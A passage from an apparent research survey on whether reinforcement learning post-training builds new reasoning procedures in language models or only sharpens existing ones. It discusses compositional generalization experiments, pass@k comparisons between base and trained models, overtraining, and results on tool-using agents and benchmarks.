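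Qwen3-4B's pre-training data presumably covered Boolean algebra, and the model could have recognised XOR from its behaviour even without the name. But absorption is also a textbook law, so its absence is some evidence that the model was not just recalling textbook laws.

### Countdown and chained maths problems

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, distinguish solving longer problems from arranging familiar steps in a new way. They measured the two separately in Countdown, a number puzzle, by drawing each solution as a tree of operations. After reward training on puzzles with three and four numbers, Qwen2.5 models of three sizes solved 68% to 75% of five-number puzzles within 32 tries, and 41% to 45% of six-number puzzles.

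To test whether the model could learn new arrangements, the researchers removed every training puzzle built on the pattern A/B + C, including the four-number versions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to use the pattern, first with three numbers and then with four. The base model could already write expressions of this form, but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. Much of the gain therefore came from learning when to use the pattern, which supporters of the elicitation view could accept.

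The shape of the tree also affected how well the model learned. To write A/(B − C/D), the model has to commit to dividing A before it has written the divisor. The 1.5B model was right 61% of the time when it divided one number by an expression with three numbers, and 88% of the time when each side had two numbers. Models trained on example solutions learned the patterns in a different order, so the difficulty does not come from the puzzle alone.

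Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, applied the idea to ordinary maths by chaining problems together. In their example, the first problem is to find the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, which is 7. They call this sum X, replace a 1 in a second problem with Y, and state that Y is 6 less than X. The model has to solve the first problem to get the second one right, but the reward depends only on the final answer.

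The researchers trained models on chains of two problems and tested them on chains of three. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.39%, against 40.27% for the same model after reward training on the original, separate problems. Larger models gained about 10 to 27 percentage points. On six standard benchmarks, where the problems are not chained, the 4B model's average rose only from 28.1% to 30.3% with the same number of training problems. The average was 24.8% when the researchers put two problems side by side without linking them, and 28.0% when they gave the model the first answer, so the benefit seems to come from having to work out a value and then use it. However, the models' pre-training data are unknown, so this is weaker evidence for a new procedure than the grammar experiment.

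### Practising the parts separately

Yuan and colleagues' finding that practice on single functions does not teach composition also holds for other tasks. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (September 2026), He, Li and colleagues used operations on data structures such as lists and search trees. A single-step problem might ask the model to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composed problem might add two more steps, deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

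Reward training on single steps made the models better at those steps but did little for composed problems, while reward training on composed problems improved both. The difference was largest when the model had to work out several branches and then merge them. On these problems, the model trained on single steps performed close to the base model, and its accuracy soon fell to nearly zero as the problems grew, although it still got almost all the individual steps right. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions did well on problems of the trained length, but on longer problems it did much worse than reward training.

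Part of the explanation is that errors accumulate. If a model gets each step wrong 1% of the time, independently, it will fail 26% of tasks with 30 steps. The other part is that composed problems lead to situations that single-step practice rarely includes. He and colleagues combine the two in a bound:

P(failure) ≤ C · ε

Here ε is the error rate on single-step problems, and C measures how poorly those problems cover the situations that arise in a composed one. For a task with T steps, C is at least T when the model has some chance of reaching every step without a mistake. Errors don't accumulate when we infer single-step accuracy from accuracy on composed problems. The first step of a composed problem is a single-step problem, so a model that usually completes the whole task must usually get that step right.

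Composed practice brought only modest gains on tasks that needed skills the model had not trained on, such as turning a story about clinic appointments into a search tree.

### What the model needs before reward training

To test what pre-training has to provide, Abdulsalam and colleagues also varied how strongly the pre-training sequences in the grammar experiment favoured contractions over expansions. With a low weight on contractions, the model never reliably developed macros during reward training. With higher weights, it developed them earlier and used them more. They then built a control dataset with about as many contractions as one of the successful runs, but with fewer of them in a row. The model trained on it behaved much like the low-weight models, so a model needed to have seen contractions applied one after another, not just often.

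Reward training also needs some successes to start from. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) distinguishes whether a base model can carry out each step from whether it ever produces a complete solution. For example, one step moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. In that order, they turn 52481 into 24815 and then 54815.

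Three small models carried out each operation almost perfectly on its own, but none solved any of 150 test problems that combined operations, even with 64 tries at each. Reward training did not help two of them, but the third, Google's Gemma-3-1B, reached an average accuracy of 47.6%. Qu later found that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before reward training. Fine-tuning on a few worked examples can also give a model some initial successes. After fine-tuning on 100 combinations, Qwen3-1.7B solved 6.4% of test problems, and reward training raised this to 45.2%. In the grammar experiment, the level 1 problems probably provided the initial successes, as the base model could solve half of them within 64 tries.

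The strongest counter-evidence is in Ma and Anand's *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026). Their models were given three pairs of coloured grids and had to write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The main model, Qwen3-8B, could not do this at all before fine-tuning. After it learned programs with one operation, reward training left its success rate on two-operation programs at 1% or less, even with 64 tries. Fine-tuning on 100 two-operation programs raised the rate to about 18%. Reward training then added about two percentage points at 64 tries, but this advantage disappeared by 512 tries.

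The 100 examples worked only if they could not be solved with a single operation. Flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, so a model can learn that example as one operation. Training on programs with such shortcuts left the success rate at 1% or less. These results count against reward training as a source of new procedures, but they support the broader view that training on outputs can build them, because supervised fine-tuning gave the model an ability it had shown no sign of before. Ma and Anand gave partial credit in some runs, which did not help, so a lack of rewards may not be the only reason reward training failed.

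In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (July 2026), Shen, Li and colleagues pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, fine-tuned them on lines of possible play, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. The better a model had learned to predict human games, the better it did after reward training. Models that had seen more games also improved faster per unit of computation. The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on maths.

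On easy puzzles, reward training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves more often. Shen and colleagues describe these correct moves as nearly absent before training, but their threshold would include a move with a probability of 4%, which would appear in about half of all sets of 16 samples. Their results are better evidence that reward training depends on pre-training than that it creates something new.

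### Whether a new combination is a new ability

The main objection is that all the parts of any seemingly new procedure came from earlier training. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or both. They then rewarded the models for solving longer puzzles. Models that had learned only one method levelled off at about 50% or 60%. Those that had learned both reached at least 95%, mainly by choosing the right method for each puzzle, and no third method appeared. The models also became better at carrying out long chains of steps, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues count this as improving an existing method.

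For them, a new ability would be a pattern of reasoning absent from the earlier training. Abdulsalam and colleagues require only a valid procedure that the base model almost never completes, even with far more tries, and that the trained model uses repeatedly. In their words, "The base model provides the ingredients; RL builds the procedures." The first group could describe a macro as a compressed version of known steps, while Abdulsalam and colleagues could describe the same macro as a new rule, and both descriptions would be accurate.

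The strictest standard would require the base model to have no chance of producing the answer. No result could meet it, because a language model normally gives every token, and therefore every possible answer, some probability. In practice, researchers can only show that successes are very rare. The grammar model made 1,024 attempts at each of its 32 hardest problems and never succeeded. Those 32,768 failures put its average success rate on these problems below about 1 in 11,000. Whether the ability counts as absent at that rate depends on how many attempts anyone could make. The same question arises in Liu and colleagues' ProRL, for longer training runs on ordinary benchmarks.

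A model that already has the ingredients of a procedure can still learn something by combining them, just as a pupil who can multiply single digits, carry and add still learns something on first managing 47 × 36. Yuan and colleagues make a similar comparison with how people acquire skills. The objection about ingredients is stronger against the idea that reward training can produce any kind of reasoning, since in all the successful experiments the model combined or compressed steps it already knew. *OMEGA* (2025) tested models on maths problems that needed a different strategy from the one they had practised. Reward training improved their results on the practised kind of problem, but in most cases their accuracy on the others stayed near zero.

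## The view that the gains are fitted to familiar kinds of problem

Sceptics would have predicted the *OMEGA* result. They think prompting and post-training lead a model to produce solutions like those in its training data, so its accuracy falls as problems become less familiar. This would explain why benchmark scores rise so readily, since most benchmark questions closely resemble problems in the training data and a model can answer them by following a known pattern. The steps it writes look like reasoning because it imitates solutions that people reasoned out.

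### Changing the rules and the wording

An ordinary benchmark can't test this view, so researchers began to alter tasks that models could already do. Some changed a rule that nearly all text follows. Wu and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 added numbers much less accurately in base 9, where 7 + 5 makes 13, than in base 10. A person who understands carrying needs only to carry at nine instead of ten.

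In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues studied tasks with many dependent steps, such as multiplying long numbers. They drew each solution as a graph of steps and concluded that the models were matching pieces of graphs from their training data, without necessarily learning a general procedure. Such matching can get parts of an answer right, such as the last digit of 47 × 36, which depends only on 7 × 6.

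In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 school maths problems into templates whose names and numbers they could change. They also added clauses, some of them irrelevant. An irrelevant clause in the earlier parcel question might be "5 of the parcels are slightly smaller than the rest". The answer would still be 105, but a model that habitually uses every number might subtract another 5. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) reports that irrelevant clauses cut accuracy by up to 65%.

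Newer models do much better on these problems. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) made seven kinds of change, at increasing strength, to the same 100 problems. Only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when the text contained distractions. The stronger models largely handled changes in format and wording. A sceptic can reply that the problems and their altered versions have been public for years, so newer models may have trained on both.

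Models still show weaknesses on harder problems. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) altered olympiad problems by renaming variables, moving the same mathematics to another setting or adding plausible but irrelevant information. In other versions, experts exploited mathematical conventions and unstated assumptions. It lists examples on which frontier models lost accuracy. Because these examples were chosen, and some were designed to mislead, they show that the weakness exists but not how common it is.

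Accuracy can also drop for reasons other than unfamiliarity. New numbers may make the arithmetic harder, which is why *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) garbles how a problem is presented but leaves its mathematics intact. An added clause may make the question ambiguous. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* recommends giving people the problems that no method solves, to find out whether the model or the question is at fault.

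### Models trained on strings of letters

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that a chain of thought reproduces patterns from the training data and fails when the test data differ. Like Abdulsalam and colleagues, they trained small models from scratch on data they had generated.

The problems use strings of letters and two operations. One replaces every letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. A typical problem applies two operations in a row, and the model has to write the intermediate string before the answer.

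On pairs of operations from the training data, the models got both the working and the answer exactly right 100% of the time. This fell to 0.01% on a new pair of familiar operations, and to zero when the pair included an operation the models had not practised. The models also failed when the strings were one letter longer or shorter than in training, and tended to add or drop letters to match the training length. Noise in the question also worsened performance, especially extra tokens.

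In the test of new pairs, the models practised three of the four possible pairs of operations and then had to carry out the fourth, which was moving the first letter to the end twice. Their working was right every time, and only the final answer was wrong. In another test, the models practised two operations in one order and then had to apply them in the other. Every answer was right, because the order makes no difference to the result, but all the working was wrong. Zhao and colleagues take these results as a sign of pattern matching, since the models' answers did not follow from their working.

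However, the training data was poorly suited to teaching the models a general rule. Moving a letter 13 places twice returns it to where it started, and the two mixed pairs have the same effect as each other, so the three practised pairs had only two distinct effects. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025) found that models learn to handle new combinations as data and model size grow, provided the training covers enough of the possible tasks. Zhao and colleagues themselves found that the models quickly learned an unseen pair when it made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data, which they attributed to the similarity between the old and new patterns. Supporters of the elicitation view could say that the models were already close to being able to handle the unseen pair.

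The paper also offers a theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

Here R_test is the expected loss on test problems, R_train is the average loss on n training examples, and B is the largest possible loss. Δ measures how far the two distributions differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). The theorem limits how bad the test results can be, but it does not imply that they must get worse as Δ grows. If every test problem is of a kind that never occurs in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss, so it rules out no result, not even perfect transfer. The argument therefore depends on the experiments.

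Toy models may not represent large ones, either in size or in the variety of what they learn. The models trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B on the same kind of data and saw similar trends, which partly answers the objection about size. But the fine-tuning still covered only a few operations, and they acknowledge that letter strings lack the richness of natural language. The models also learned only from worked examples. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, next-token training did not teach a model to combine functions either, but training with rewards did.

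### When written reasoning helps

*Boule or Baguette?*, a Harvard study by Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), found that a chain of thought helps on some problems that need longer solutions than any in training, and does harm on others. If it only copied familiar solutions, it should be of little use on any of these problems. The researchers built a set of 23 million statements in propositional logic, with proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check each step. They fine-tuned some models to write a proof before judging a statement true or false, and others to answer immediately. The training statements had proofs no longer than the median, and the test statements needed longer ones.

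Writing a proof helped models on broad, shallow sets, which contain many different statements with fairly short proofs, but hurt them on narrow, deep ones. The deepest set used versions of the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must hold at least two pigeons. Proofs of these statements can be extremely long, and 7-billion-parameter models that answered directly beat those that wrote proofs by as much as 50 percentage points.

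The proof-writing models generally made fewer wrong judgements, but on deep problems they often kept writing without reaching a verdict. A correct verdict did not always come with a valid proof.

To study the trade-off in a simpler setting, the researchers gave one-layer transformers B separate chains of symbols and asked whether one symbol leads to another. The models trained on pairs of symbols that were close together and were tested on pairs further apart. As the number of chains grew, the accuracy of direct answers fell in proportion to 1/B², while models that first listed a whole chain stayed accurate. Longer chains favored the direct models, because the one relevant symbol is harder to pick out in a long list. Doubling the width of the network doubled the chain length that the direct models could learn, but raised it by a factor of only √2, or about 1.4, for the models that wrote out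 the chain.

This supports a more moderate scepticism than Zhao and colleagues'. Written steps can make a new statement resemble familiar ones, because the same small steps recur, but a very long series of steps is itself unfamiliar. The study used fixed proofs and supervised fine-tuning, and Tong and colleagues caution that models that develop their own reasoning through reinforcement learning may behave differently.

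### Programs that make unfamiliar tasks familiar

Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT turned this into practical advice in a July 2026 blog post. They argue that language models are poor at combining their skills, and that the program around a model can do much of this for it. This program, called a harness, decides what text the model sees, runs the model's code and passes on the results. Many harnesses add every action and result to one growing prompt, which looks less and less like anything in training.

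Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, tested an alternative called the recursive language model, which stores a long document outside the prompt. The main model writes code that cuts the document into pieces, sends each piece to a model in a fresh call and combines the answers. Each call gets a short, ordinary request, however long the document is. The researchers describe such calls as "locally in-distribution".

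They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with GRPO on short tasks, both with and without the program, and tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times longer. Without the program, the model often scored higher on the short training tasks but much lower on the long ones. With the program, its scores on long tasks stayed close to its training scores. Strategies also carried over between subjects. After practice at finding documents with a similar writing style, the model got better at finding analogous maths problems.

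These results support the sceptics about the network by itself, since the same training transferred far less without the program. But the main model still had to learn how to divide a task, and it applied what it had learned to new material. The argument also risks being circular. The researchers loosely define an in-distribution prompt as one that language models can reasonably respond to, so models succeed on in-distribution prompts almost by definition. The researchers therefore also compared the main model's code and actions on training and test tasks. Similar actions went with similar scores for the recursive program, but not always for Pi, a more conventional harness.

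If a trained model reuses its strategies, it might also use them where they don't fit. *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy* (Hurley, 2026) looked for this with a task that asked how many different people had sent emails, where adding up the totals from separate pieces counts some people twice. The trained model made this mistake no more often than the original model, but the test was small, and one measure of harm changed from −0.08 to −0.46 when only the random seed changed.

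A program can also help without any training. Zhang and Khattab, in *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, report that GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of a set of long problems made of connected smaller ones. Inside the recursive program it solved 50.6%, although its score on the maths problems fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. With added tips, the overall score rose to 65.6%. Another model wrote the tips after reading failed attempts at the same benchmark, so part of this last gain may be specific to that test.

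### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3%, a figure from ARC Prize that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

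ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two setups in its account of the previous version, which scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one. In the standard setup, the model chooses which notes to carry forward as it plays. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Both additions are general features of OpenAI's service and contain no hints about the games.

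The weights are the same in both setups, so a low score can reflect what the model can keep in its context, not just how well it reasons. This weakens any sceptical argument that relies on a failure under one setup. The high scores are also hard to explain by familiarity alone, since the earlier Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. But developers could prepare for the general format, and ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

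### Open problems in mathematics

The strongest evidence against the sceptical view comes from previously unsolved problems. In October 2026, an internal Anthropic model produced a proof refuting two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (October 2026). In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026).

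The models could not have copied these proofs from their training data, and specialists who knew the established methods had not found them. This refutes the strong form of the view, that models can only fill in solution patterns they have already seen. A weaker form could still be true, because a new proof may combine many familiar steps, much as Zhang and colleagues suggest for long tasks. A few successes are also weak evidence of how reliably a model handles an ordinary question with a misleading clause.

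We also can't tell from the proofs which part of training made them possible, because the finished systems combine pre-training, post-training and a great deal of computation while answering. To credit reward training, for example, one would have to test the model from before that stage on the same problems with the same amount of computation.

The three views imply different results for such comparisons. The table gives each view in its pure form, though the same model could fit different columns in different rows.

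| | Brings out existing abilities | Builds new procedures | Fits familiar kinds of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Problems the base model leaves unsolved** | The base model solves most of them if it gets enough tries or a better prompt | The trained model solves some that the base model misses even with far more tries | Gains are limited to problems close to the training examples |
| **Other subjects** | Gains appear wherever the base model already has the skill | Gains appear where the new procedure applies and the model knows the separate steps | Gains shrink as the subject moves away from the training data |
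| **Changed contexts** | The model adapts if it could already use such information | The model adapts if training rewarded it for using new information | The model often gives the answer that fits the usual version |
| **Internal mechanisms** | The same mechanisms operate, but more often or more reliably | Mechanisms appear that the base model lacked, and disabling them removes the new skill | The changes respond to the form of the problem and fail when the form changes |

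## Does reinforcement learning solve problems the base model could not?

To find out whether reward training brings out old abilities or builds new ones, researchers give the base model many tries at the problems that the trained model solves. Their usual measure is pass@k. When a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

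pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark's score is the average over its problems. The table shows how the value for a single problem grows with k.

| Chance of success on one try (p) | k = 8 | k = 256 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% | 2.5% | 9.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 23% | 64% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 92% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 8 | 66% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

At k = 1 the measure is ordinary accuracy, which is nearly the same for a problem the model solves once in 100 tries as for one it never solves. At k = 256 the model scores 92% on the first problem and 0% on the second. A large k therefore shows which problems a model can solve at all, but gives little information about how reliably it solves them.

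Which of two models scores higher can depend on k, the number of tries allowed per problem. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 10% of its tries, while a trained model solves the first on 90% of its tries and never solves the second. With one try per problem, the trained model's expected score is 45% and the base model's is 10%. With 256 tries per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both problems and scores 100%, while the trained model solves only the first and scores 50%.

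### The base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this reversal in maths, coding and visual reasoning. For maths, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems with one try (k = 1), but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of university-level quantitative problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. When the researchers trained a model themselves, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but pass@256 fell.

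Some researchers infer that reward training makes a model quicker to find solutions the base model already had, and that its reasoning stays within the base model's limits. When they also compared the models on individual problems from AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved.

A further argument uses perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. It is e raised to the average loss per token, with the loss defined as in supervised fine-tuning. The trained model's answers were about as predictable to the base model as the more predictable of the base model's own answers. This evidence is weaker, partly because the test used only two problems. An average can also obscure a decisive step that the base model would rarely take. If one token in a 1,000-token answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under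 the base model, it adds only 0.007 to the average loss, yet the base model would almost never write that answer.

Yue and colleagues don't extend their conclusion to all training on outputs. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions clearly beat its base model at every k they tested, which they attribute to reasoning patterns it learned from the stronger model. They also leave open whether much longer reward training would eventually let a model solve problems its base model could not.

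### Lucky guesses

The more tries a model gets, the more likely it is to reach a right answer through bad reasoning. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would have a pass@1024 of 64%. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that pass@k therefore overstates what base models can do. It proposes a stricter measure, CoT-pass@k, which counts a try only if both the chain of thought and the answer are correct.

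Wen and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a reward-trained version of it. On ordinary pass@k the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 tries. The gap was wider on the 2025 problems, which came out after the base model's training data ended. On two easier sets, including MATH-500, the difference was small because the base model solved most problems properly within a few tries. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. They suspect this is because Minerva includes many physics problems and free-form answers, while the training problems were all maths with whole-number answers.

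Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection that a base model might reach correct answers by guessing. They read the solutions to problems that a model solved on fewer than 5% of its tries. The base model had found at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems on the school maths set GSM8K, and to five of six on AIME 2024, leaving out one unclear case. They also found that the base model caught up in coding, where an answer has to pass a set of tests and guessing rarely works. However, Wen and colleagues cite AceReason-Nemotron, a reward-trained model that kept its lead over its base model on recent coding problems.

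The two groups' findings on AIME are hard to reconcile, and neither check is decisive. The other group checked only six problems. Wen and colleagues checked far more solutions, but used an 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to judge them. They ran it several times on each solution and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. However, the judging model was meant to reject incomplete reasoning as well as wrong reasoning, so it may have rejected some solutions from the base model that were terse but sound.

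Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward for the answer alone should improve the reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, β the same chance for unsound reasoning, and c the share of attempts with sound reasoning. If the model makes many attempts at each question, the average GRPO advantages are

sound reasoning: (1 − c)(α − β) / σ

unsound reasoning: −c(α − β) / σ

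where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as α is larger than β, training makes sound reasoning more common. For example, if α is 0.9, β is 0.1 and a fifth of the attempts are sound, the averages are +1.46 and −0.36.

This is a good argument that reward training improves reasoning, but not that it produces reasoning the base model lacked, because if c is zero, there are no sound attempts to reinforce. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about α and β can also fail when a habit from pre-training gives right answers for wrong reasons. When they repeated the training, the model learned to answer most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

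### Longer training and overtraining

Another reply is that the training runs were too short. In ProRL (2025), Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier runs stopped before the model had explored much, and that many covered only one subject, such as maths. Long runs tend to stall because the penalty for drifting from the original model, which serves as the reference model, eventually outweighs the reward. ProRL's remedy, described in a later version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), is to update the reference model from time to time, as DeepSeek-AI did.

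According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team found new reasoning patterns after this training but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, an article about a successor to ProRL, says the extra steps extended what models could solve. But after thousands of steps, the gains shrank and the model sometimes got worse.

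Chen and colleagues, in their June 2026 study of overtraining, offer an explanation for such losses. In their runs, the model made eight attempts at each problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the best simple estimate of p is 1/8, which gives

pass@256 = 1 − (7/8)^256 = 1 − 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵

If a model solves a problem with probability p = 1/8 per attempt, more training on that problem can make it succeed more reliably, but pass@256 is already almost 1. The derivative of pass@k with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1). For k = 256, this is 256 when p is zero and about 4 × 10⁻¹³ when p is 1/8. Therefore, only problems without a single success can raise pass@256 noticeably, and most updates come from other problems. Those updates still concentrate probability on the solutions the model already produces most often. Because the model uses the same weights for every problem, they can also make rare solutions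 to other problems rarer.

If every value of p was equally likely beforehand, the expected pass@256 after one success in eight tries is 99.9%, even allowing for the chance that the success was luck. Eight failures are less informative. When p = 5%, the model fails all eight tries 66% of the time, although it would almost certainly solve the problem in 256 tries.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs, or passes through a set of about 7,500 maths problems. From epoch 5 to epoch 20, its average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its average pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Sampling a trained model's answers more randomly does not fully repair this kind of loss. When Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of one trained model's answers to match the base model's, the base model still did better at large k.

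The model may have learned to solve some new problems even though its average fell. Across these two benchmarks and AIME 2025, the base model had failed 265 problems on all 256 tries. The trained model solved 70 of them at least once after two epochs, and 38 at the end of training. But by then it no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems the base model had solved.

Some of these gains and losses are due to chance. If the probability of solving a problem is the same in two rounds of 256 tries, a single success is equally likely to fall in either round, and five successes would all fall in the second round about 3% of the time. Only three of the 70 newly solved problems had five or more correct answers after training, while 32 of the 152 lost problems had at least five from the base model. The evidence that training removed solutions is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it added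 any, though a few of the gains are hard to explain by chance.

The researchers also trained versions of the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on both of the harder benchmarks they tested. GRPO would learn nothing from such problems, so they used a method that makes failed attempts less likely even when no attempt succeeds. The model therefore never saw a correct solution to these problems during the updates. The most likely explanation is that suppressing its usual mistakes shifted probability to solutions it could already produce.

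Their own method concentrates training on problems the model rarely or never solves. It kept pass@256 level with or slightly above the base model on three benchmarks and raised it from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, or three more problems out of 30. Its pass@1 was a little lower than GRPO's on all four benchmarks. The experiments used one 7B model and one training run per method, so they are stronger evidence that the loss is avoidable than that the method can solve problems the base model could not.

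### Help from a stronger model

If the model never solves a problem, it needs a correct solution from somewhere else. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses solutions from a stronger model. The researchers first give the model 256 tries at each training problem to find out which it solves easily, rarely or never. They then fine-tune it on the stronger model's solutions to 20 problems, half of which it solves only after many tries and half of which it does not solve. Next, they train it with GRPO on a range of problems chosen so that it can sometimes solve enough of them. They repeat all this three times.

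Across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the models with the 9.8-point average gain solved 226 of the 538 problems that the base models had left unsolved. They also failed on 38 problems that the base models had solved, which left 350 unsolved in total.

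This is a much better balance of gains and losses than Chen and colleagues found, but it can't all be credited to reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues compared the full method only with the base model and ordinary reward training, so their results don't show how much the worked solutions would have achieved alone. Ma and Anand's coloured-grid experiments suggest that it could be a lot. The gains also varied, and for Qwen3-8B, ordinary reward training did better than the curriculum at pass@256 on two of the three benchmarks.

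The baseline for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B looks suspiciously low. Wen and colleagues trusted this model to check competition solutions, yet in this study it solved only 15.2% of MATH-500 on the first try. A limit on answer length or a problem with reading its answers might explain the low score, in which case some of the improvement would come from learning to finish within the limit or answer in the expected format.

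### Agents that use tools

More attempts can't always make up for too few steps within each attempt. For example, an agent that relies on a search tool to find the nationality of a film's director has to look up the director first, then search for that person's nationality. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore measure pass@(k, T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt may use up to T rounds of search. At T = 0, the model has to answer from memory, and the measure is ordinary pass@k.

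They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions, once with GRPO and once by supervised fine-tuning on expert search sequences for the same questions. Given 64 attempts of up to five rounds each, the GRPO-trained agent solved 81 of 100 two-step questions like the one about the director, the original model solved 77, and the supervised model solved 73. On a single attempt, the original model scored 36.3% and the GRPO-trained agent 33.5%. GRPO therefore increased the number of questions the agent could solve over many attempts but not its single-attempt accuracy, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found in maths. On maths problems without the search tool, the training made no difference to how many problems the model could solve over many attempts.

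Reinforcement learning slightly increased the number of questions the agent could solve. The reward-trained agent solved five questions that the original model missed, and missed one that the original model solved. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. The difference from supervised fine-tuning is clearer: the reward-trained agent solved nine questions that the fine-tuned agent missed, and missed one that the fine-tuned agent solved. The fine-tuned agent's searches had also become much less varied, with an average of 15 different search sequences in 64 attempts at a question, compared with 40 for the original model and 46 for the reward-trained agent.

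Zhai and colleagues define an expanded capability as solving a problem that the base model could not solve with any number of tries. They think the training produced its gain by shifting probability towards strategies the base model already used occasionally, which would not meet that definition. Both agents stopped benefiting from further searches after two rounds.

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a much broader comparison, found that post-training usually reduces the value of extra tries in tool use as well. It compared 14 base models with their developers' post-trained versions on three benchmarks that involve calling software functions or shopping on a simulated website. The base models worked inside a simple harness with a short prompt and lenient parsing of their tool calls. The pattern was clearest in Gemma-4-31B, whose base version solved over 85%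 of the shopping tasks within 128 tries, while the post-trained version solved 56%. Post-training raised the share of these tasks solved on every try from zero to 26.0%, but it also raised the share never solved from 12.4% to 44.0%.

To put this effect into one number, Oh and colleagues calculate how much a model gains from retrying, on a scale from 0 to 1:

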